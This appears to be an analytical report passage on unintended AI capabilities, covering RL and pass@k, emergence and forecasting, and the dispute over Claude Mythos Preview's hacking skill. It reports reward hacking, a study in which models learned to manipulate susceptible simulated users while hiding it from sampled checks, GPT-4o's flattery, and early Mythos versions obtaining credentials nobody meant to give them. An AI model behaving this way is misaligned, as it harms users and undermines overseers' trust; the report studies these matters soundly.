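Critics soon argued that R1-Zero's training had added less than it seemed. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model sometimes corrected itself even before any reinforcement learning. They also found that a bias in the training formula makes answers longer, especially wrong ones, so longer answers don't necessarily reflect better reasoning.

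In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models did better after reinforcement learning when allowed one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both were allowed many.

This can happen when training makes a model reliable on some problems and worse on others. Take two problems and made-up success rates:

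| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 72% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue's team therefore checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand and used coding problems, where guesses rarely pass the tests.

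Whether the base model has the ability depends on how people can use it. If an automatic test can pick out the one correct program among 128, the base model has a usable capability that a single attempt would probably miss. The ability is of little use when nobody can tell which of the 128 answers is right. On this view, reinforcement learning often makes a model do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. R1-Zero's base model could probably check its own work already, and training made it more likely to do so.

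That explanation is incomplete, because agents in hide-and-seek began with random movements and could not have built a fort in any realistic number of tries. A language model starts with much more ability, but longer training may also give it abilities it didn't start with. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. It improved most on tasks where the base model had been weakest.

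The two results are compatible because short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while long training on unfamiliar kinds can build new abilities step by step. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones of late 2026, so how much reinforcement learning adds to the larger models is still unsettled. A company that wants to know what its training might bring out should at least let the base model attempt each problem many times.

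### Training on users' approval

A model rewarded for people's approval can earn it by being helpful or by telling people what they want to hear. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a learned model of preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It did so because it found that using the preference model for more steps could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the company wants.

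*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate users who gave good feedback in response. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a company that checked a random sample of conversations might see almost nothing wrong.

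In this experiment, the reward created a propensity to manipulate people, while telling susceptible users from others is a capability. That capability may have come largely from pretraining, since a model that predicts text well has to infer a good deal about the writer, but the reward gave the model a use for it. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real customers.

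On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

The flattery was a bad tendency that required no new capability. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

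## Whether new abilities can be forecast

A company that knows an unintended ability is coming can write a test for it, add safeguards or delay the release. Before training a language model, researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately it will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. A simple version for a model with $N$ parameters is

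$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Researchers fit the constants $c$ and $\alpha$ to small models. The exponent $\alpha$ is negative, so larger models have lower loss. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.1 and a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 3.0. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79, so the formula predicts 2.38 at 10 billion parameters and 1.89 at 100 billion. Similar formulas exist for data and computation, and they work best when a developer increases all three together.

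Particular abilities improve much less regularly as models grow, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing gets 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%.

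A language model's performance on a specific task is harder to predict than its average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict. If one token in a million is part of an addition problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0.1, the average loss falls by only about 0.000002. A model can therefore learn to add without visibly changing the loss curve.

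This matters commercially because a developer can estimate a large model's loss from small, cheap ones before paying for the training run. Ganguli and colleagues say scaling laws "de-risk" the investment. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes much of the decade's boom in AI investment to faith in these laws. But the developer can't say precisely which abilities will come with a lower loss. For example, Ganguli and colleagues found that larger general language models were increasingly good at making recommendations, with very little relevant training data.

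### Are the jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. In each case, small models did no better than guessing and a larger one did clearly better. Here are some of them:

| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | $9 \times 10^{19}$ |
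| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher, 280 billion | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

GPT-3's developers misjudged the last ability. When the largest version of GPT-3 failed the test for it, they suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model. Google later succeeded by scaling up a model of the same general kind as GPT-3.

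The size at which an ability appears can vary, so the sizes in the table for one company's models are a poor guide to another's. On one arithmetic test, Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much training compute as GPT-3 before they improved. Wei and colleagues also expect better data to let abilities appear in smaller models.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that models improve smoothly and that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. More than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two ways of scoring. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option above all the others.

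To see how exact matching can create a jump, suppose that a task has ten steps and that every step must be right. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting a step right | Loss per step (−ln) | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
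| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The average number of correct steps less than doubles from the first model to the last, but a reader who looks only at the last column would see no ability in the first model and a nearly reliable one in the last.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 and related models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. Small tests also miss weak abilities. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When the researchers added enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

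The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at three-digit addition look less dramatic. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, overall scores of 8% and 80% correspond to getting 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a big improvement, but accuracy per digit roughly doubles while the overall score rises tenfold.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection and argued that exact matching can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. Suppose a question has two options and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The model's score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The *Brier score*, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore the multiple-choice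 tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, the jumps disappeared. They also made the performance of image networks appear to jump by scoring it more harshly.

This is strong evidence that many of the published jumps came from the scoring. It is weaker evidence about the rest, since most companies had not released the outputs that Schaeffer and colleagues would have needed to rescore. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The two sides also agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved even in models whose scores were still near chance, but said this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

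### Why a smooth cause can still surprise

An all-or-nothing score is the right measure for tasks where partial success is useless, such as addressing a parcel, writing a program that must run, or carrying out a break-in that needs ten successful steps. For these tasks, a rise in the score from 0.11 to 0.90 is a real change.

Knowing that the cause is smooth helps only if a forecaster measures it, and small errors matter. Suppose that a laboratory expects its next model to get 95% of steps right and it actually gets 99%. For a ten-step task, the laboratory would have predicted a success rate of 60% instead of 90%. For a 50-step task, it would have predicted 8% instead of 61%. (Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's mistakes cluster on particular problems, it will complete more tasks than the formula suggests.)

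A forecaster also needs to know which steps to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues could count wrong digits because they already knew the task was addition. A developer who had never thought to test addition could not have used a smooth curve drawn afterwards to predict the ability.

### The random seed

A number called the *random seed* determines a model's random starting parameters and, usually, the random order of its training data. Most studies of scaling train only one model at each size, so their results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

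In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, which differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth curve, depending on the seeds.

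The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so harsh scoring did not create them. The task also had a real minimum model size, since single-layer models always failed on the longer numbers, no matter how wide they were.

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so the team imitated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models. They reset part of the final layers at random and trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They made 80 versions for each mixture:

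| Model | MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores of the 80 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | More than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around or above 25% |

The versions that scored near 0% did worse than guessing because they did not answer in the required format. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models learn to fill in a multiple-choice exam than of how they learn history or law. On the training text, the losses of the 80 versions formed a single smooth cluster, although their exam results were split. This matters for forecasting because it shows that two models with about the same overall loss can differ in whether they have a particular ability.

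In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. They used Pythia, a set of language models with snapshots saved throughout training, and studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely with the seed. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next.

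The jump coincided with a change in the model's *attention heads*, components that select which earlier tokens the model uses at each point. The researchers took the last snapshot in which the model failed and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next snapshot. This closed most of the performance gap between the two snapshots. The model could apparently already do the rest of the task, and failed mainly because these heads selected the wrong tokens.

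An artificial task shows why such learning can be sudden. A small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 16 was odd or even. Finding two of the bits doesn't help, because the third can still make the sum odd or even, so partial progress brings little reward. When the researchers pushed the network's attention heads towards the right bits, it learned almost at once. With 32 bits and no such help, it almost never learned within 10,000 steps, except in the simplest cases.

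These results fit a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues that language models learn many small skills abruptly, at different times, and that the loss curve is smooth because it averages all these jumps. The evidence comes from elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. If they do, an honest forecast would be a probability, such as a 70% chance that the next model can do a certain task. A company that trains only one very large model at a time would learn little about whether 70% was right.

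### Forecasting a named ability

Forecasters have other methods besides extending a curve of test scores. Zhao and colleagues mention work by Charlie Snell and others in which some abilities appeared in smaller models after fine-tuning on the task. A developer could therefore fine-tune its small models on a worrying task to see whether the ability is close to appearing. Kearns combined the results of many tests with model size to estimate a few underlying abilities. This method predicted scores on tests left out of the calculation better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

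Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further and tried to predict when an ability would appear during a particular training run. The ability was induction, described earlier, in which a model completes repeated patterns. Induction depends on two components, and the one that records preceding tokens usually forms first, so Howe used it as an early sign of induction.

He trained 45 small models on an invented language. Thirty could learn induction. To measure false alarms, he made sure the other 15 could not, either by removing all repetition from their data or by giving them a single layer. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The early sign came a median of 975 steps sooner, a lead of about 15% of the training before induction appeared. It predicted the order in which the models would learn induction with a rank correlation of 0.977, where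 1 is perfect.

A rule based on the training loss ranked them equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the ability was already forming. A high correlation alone is therefore not much use to someone who wants time to act.

Howe then tested his forecasting rule on new models without further changes. For each model, the rule gave a 300-step range in which induction should appear. Induction appeared within that range in 10 out of 10 models with a different design and 9 out of 10 with a different invented language. None of the six new models that could not learn induction set off an alarm.

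He also tried to break the rule, and succeeded twice. He first built a language in which the early component was useful for something other than induction. Ten models that could not learn induction formed the component anyway, and all ten set off false alarms. The false alarms stopped when he also required a slight improvement in the model's behaviour on repeated text. Then he changed how fast the models learned, and the gap of 975 steps no longer held. The ratio between the two steps stayed roughly constant, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. That version of the rule was correct for all five new models.

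Howe counts the false alarms and reports the failures, which is unusually careful work for a forecasting claim. But he studied one simple ability in very small models, trained on a single consumer graphics card, and he says he has not shown that the method works for leading commercial models. Researchers know which component comes before induction, but they know of no such sign for most dangerous abilities. A laboratory that trains one enormous model also has no set of similar models that lack the ability, so it can't easily measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

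### When the trend bends

Forecasts for commercial models more often extend a trend over time. Such forecasts can be badly wrong if the trend changes. OpenAI's pretraining losses, for example, fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the change to February.

According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and further "transformative capabilities" should come between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but less than five months at the new rate of 0.156 a year. Anyone who used the old rate to plan safety tests in January 2026 would have expected far more time than the new rate allows.

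Scaling laws relate loss to resources, not dates, so the break does not refute them. A trend over time also depends on how fast a company adds computing power and how much it improves its methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then two years of improvements arrived together in a model from about March 2026. If so, some of the steep fall was catching up and may not continue. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes more modestly that the data rule out the idea that pretraining had stopped improving.

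Loss can also fall faster without an equally fast rise in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad measures of capability, ECI and MCI, did not show the break. METR, the evaluation group that analyzed OpenAI's losses, hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output.

Pretraining loss also does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds later, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan notes that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss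 than o3 but scored only 137. A forecast based on loss would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

Trends in capability have changed before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth showed no change, possibly because it allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, a difference in timing that an industry-wide trend line would not have shown.

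METR's best-known trend tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Over two years, a task length of one hour would grow to about 11 hours at the old rate and more than 100 at the new one. METR had mentioned in its original report that progress might be speeding up, but it had only six data points as evidence.

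### Abilities nobody has named

Every successful forecast described here was of an ability that researchers had already identified. Schaeffer and colleagues could look for weak signs of arithmetic because they could test models on sums, and Howe could look for the component that comes before induction because other researchers had already worked out how induction happens. Similarly, a laboratory worried about hacking can list the steps of an attack, measure how well small models perform each one, and estimate when a larger model will manage them all. The estimate may be badly wrong, but the laboratory will find that out when it tests larger models on the same steps.

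If nobody has thought of an ability, nobody has tested for it, so forecasters have no scores to extrapolate and can't count false alarms. Wei and colleagues say that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can do when prompted. The developers of the translation model that could play chess had no reason to test any size of the model on chess.

Pachocki's forecast of transformative capabilities gives a range of losses but doesn't name an ability, so many impressive results could seem to confirm it and no particular failure would count against it. A developer can reasonably respond to a sharp fall in loss by testing more widely, but someone still has to devise the tests.

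## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill

Laboratories had identified hacking as a risk and tested for it for years, yet in spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill was well above the trend. Anthropic said it had not trained the model for this skill. If so, ordinary work on a general-purpose product had produced a dangerous ability as a byproduct.

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Training had shown signs that the model was unusually capable, so the company first spent 24 hours checking its behaviour. It had never done such a check before releasing a model widely to staff. On 7 April it announced the model but gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Anthropic writes in the model's system card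 that it restricted access because of the hacking results, and that its safety policy did not require it to do so.

### What the tests found

Breaking into software takes skill at both finding flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks, called *exploits*. Anthropic's own security team published the first figures in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results on new academic benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

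| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Full control of a program, in one run at each of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Exploiting known flaws within two hours (898 tasks) | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
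| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 16 steps | 22 steps | AISI |
| Completing all 32 steps | 0 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |

The Firefox result is the most quoted and requires the most careful interpretation. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes are stronger evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit those flaws reliably than that it could exploit many different ones. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test also left out several of the browser's normal defences.

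AISI's simulated networks were also easy targets because they had no active defenders and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. On AISI's separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combines about 15 security benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview's score was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

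Some people argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI gives two reasons why they thought so. First, testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one that partners received in April was much stronger. Second, models were already scoring near the maximum on several benchmarks, so a better model could not score much higher. AISI's figures fit this explanation. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

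Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's score measure exploit development, where Mythos Preview shows a clear jump. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 prominent organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and searching on that scale will find more flaws even if the model is no better at finding them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

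### Anthropic's explanation

On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed the model's hacking skills to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which had also made it better at fixing software flaws.

Retellings have made Anthropic's claim stronger. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own statement is narrower, since a company could truthfully make it after rewarding a model for finding and repairing flaws, as long as it never rewarded the model for exploiting one.

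One argument for Anthropic is that a moderate general improvement can look like a leap when a task has many steps, as in the ten-step example earlier. In the table, average progress through AISI's simulated attack rose by just under 40% between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while completed attacks went from none to three in ten. In Anthropic's test of 7,000 entry points, the milder kinds of crash a little more than doubled, from at most about 275 to 595, while cases of full control went from none to ten. General improvement alone could therefore explain the leap in finished attacks, but so could training on security tasks, since it would also make each step more reliable.

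The model had also improved in other areas. Anthropic's general index, which combines hundreds of benchmarks, rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. This evidence is limited because most of the benchmarks are internal and too easy for this model, and Anthropic warns that a different selection could change the score. When an outside group gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning research problem, it rediscovered four of the five key ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

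### Millidge's explanation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that most of Mythos Preview's gain in hacking skill came from reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks. He thinks it was probably the first model Anthropic seriously trained this way. He calls the idea highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

His first reason is that the gains were uneven. As he reads the system card, the model improved hugely at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less in most other areas, and existing models still beat it in some. He thinks a larger model explains part of the improvement, but in his experience pretraining gives broad and fairly modest gains, and a spike in one skill usually means that somebody built training tasks for it.

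The other reason is that hacking suits reinforcement learning very well. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and the web has a huge variety of software to practise on. Anthropic already had systems for training coding agents, as well as hacking tests from its safety work that engineers could have turned into training tasks with little effort. A model that already codes well will also succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

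Anthropic's reports support the part of Millidge's hypothesis about scoring. Carlini and colleagues say that a standard tool separates real memory errors from false ones, and that all 112 flaws Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were genuine. Cheng and colleagues describe a benchmark in which programs check 16 stages of an exploit, with no human judge. A suitable reward was therefore available. This makes the hypothesis feasible but does not show that Anthropic used such a reward.

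The model's uneven profile is harder to weigh. Exploits need long chains of correct steps and many other benchmarks don't, so compounding gains in accuracy at each step would produce some unevenness anyway. But it is fair to ask why hacking, among the skills that take many steps, rose so much.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic is right, a copy of Mythos Preview trained without any security tasks would keep most of its hacking skill, and rival models that code and reason equally well would hack about equally well. If Millidge is right, the copy would lose most of the skill, and a rival could gain it by adding security tasks to a weaker model's training. He expected that open-weight models could catch up within a year with similar training, but that forecast is a poor test because general progress might also let them catch up.

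GPT-5.5 is a flawed comparison because OpenAI may have trained it directly to find software vulnerabilities. Fast Company Middle East reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first OpenAI had directly trained to do this. If GPT-5.5 had the same kind of training, its closeness to the early Mythos Preview is little evidence of whether hacking skill arises as a byproduct. OpenAI had also made an observation much like Anthropic's. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), it said that general progress in its models also brought jumps in capability, and it advertised significantly stronger security skills.

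### What Anthropic had already trained for

The most useful evidence predates the dispute. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* described Claude's earlier hacking skills as "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants". The same post announced that this was changing, as a small research team had worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws and at testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team had deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

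This was more than a one-off project. An undated Anthropic job listing, *Research Engineer*, advertises a post on a "Cybersecurity RL" team, building reinforcement learning tasks and putting them into production training runs. The listing describes the purpose as defensive. It names no models, so it doesn't show that these tasks were used to train Mythos Preview.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company later experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" that model's hacking ability during training. This suggests its engineers thought the skill might be separable from general coding. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attempt worked.

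These documents make it hard to believe that Mythos Preview had no security training of any kind, but they also contain some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company had said that it trained for finding flaws and avoided training for exploiting them. In March 2026 it described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than exploiting them, which is consistent with that policy. Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in exploitation. If the policy still held, the model gained most in the skill that Anthropic had avoided training. But Millidge would expect the same improvement if Anthropic had quietly dropped the policy.

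A middle explanation fits all of the public statements. Anthropic may have trained the model on defensive security and general coding, and its skill at exploiting flaws may have grown out of both. That would make Anthropic's sentence true and the retelling false. This explanation seems the most likely of the three, but it assumes that the October policy was still in force.

### Who could settle it

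The quickest way to resolve the dispute would be to check the list of reinforcement learning tasks used for Mythos Preview and their scoring rules. One large group of tasks that rewarded working exploits would settle it in Millidge's favor. Anthropic has this list. The contents page of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model includes sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data, so staff have already gone through such records for another purpose. The public system card mentions web pages, public and private datasets, synthetic data and "substantial post-training", which would fit almost any model.

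If the tasks turned out to be purely defensive, the list would not show how much they contributed. Retraining the model without them would show this, and researchers have done the same for dangerous biology with much smaller models, but it would be very expensive at this size. Anthropic could more cheaply run its exploit tests on the snapshots it saved during training. The results would favour the byproduct account if the skill rose with general coding scores, or Millidge's account if it rose when security tasks entered the mix. The difference between the early and April versions suggests that much of the gain came late. That points towards reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, but it fits both accounts, because companies also use reinforcement learning to train the "code, reasoning, and autonomy" that Anthropic cites.

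Anthropic could let an outsider examine the security training without making the details public. It did something similar when outside reviewers looked at whether AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic attributes the faster rise of its general index to particular advances by its human researchers, and it gave the reviewers more information about those advances than it made public.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

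Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported a second case in a joint statement on December 5. They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before making the statement, and they say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

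The statement does not identify the models or the algorithms, and it includes no information about training. According to the statement, both companies deliberately test cryptographic ability to learn what a model can do before release, but testing alone does not mean they set out to develop that ability.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

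*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, suggests that a company could partly have trained for this directly. The attack on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but an expert often has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. An automatic reward would therefore work well for complete breaks and badly for small improvements.

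The models' skill at cryptography could also have come from general training in mathematics. Both companies would want models that are good at mathematics even if they had no interest in cryptography, so a skill that came only from that training would be untargeted. The two companies made such findings within months of each other, which is consistent with this explanation because both had models that were improving fast at mathematics. The timing is equally consistent with each company having decided to train for cryptography.

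### Applying the three tests

| Ability | Untargeted? | Unforeseen? | Unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds flaws | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Mythos Preview exploits flaws | Yes, according to Anthropic | Probably, at the level reached | No |
| Unreleased models find weaknesses in cryptography | Unknown | Unknown | Not in the models tested |

Anthropic has not published a forecast made before training began, so claims about whether it foresaw Mythos Preview's hacking skill are guesses. It knew that Claude was getting good at finding flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code without special instructions. But in the company's own tests, Opus 4.6 scored near zero at developing exploits unaided. Outside forecasters had little warning either. In February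 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, faster than the eight months it had estimated in November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the February trend by a wide margin.

The July cryptography results were public, so further findings can hardly have been a complete surprise by December. Models have found weaknesses in algorithms that people rely on, but it is not publicly known whether either company predicted this before training them.

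Anthropic had clearly noticed the hacking skill by 7 April. It knew less on 24 February, when staff began using the model. Early versions sometimes obtained passwords and other credentials that nobody had meant to give them, and Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk this posed when it first deployed them internally. The researchers made their cryptography findings before release, but it is unclear from the statement whether models already on sale could have found the same weaknesses. Both companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial models.

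## Whether general intelligence could be built by accident

Hacking is a single skill, and Anthropic found it in a model that was meant to be good at almost everything. A bolder claim is that a company that wanted only a product, such as a better advertising system, could end up with AGI. The argument goes like this:

1. Markets reward systems that handle more kinds of task.
2. A system can learn general competence even if nobody designs it to.
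3. A team that isn't looking for general competence may fail to recognise it.
4. So the first general system could come from a project that never declared the aim, and could go unrecognised.

The conclusion is only that general intelligence could be built by accident, which is easy to accept. The dispute is about how likely such an accident is, and the three premises don't establish that. They could all be true even if a laboratory that wanted to build AGI were certain to build it first.

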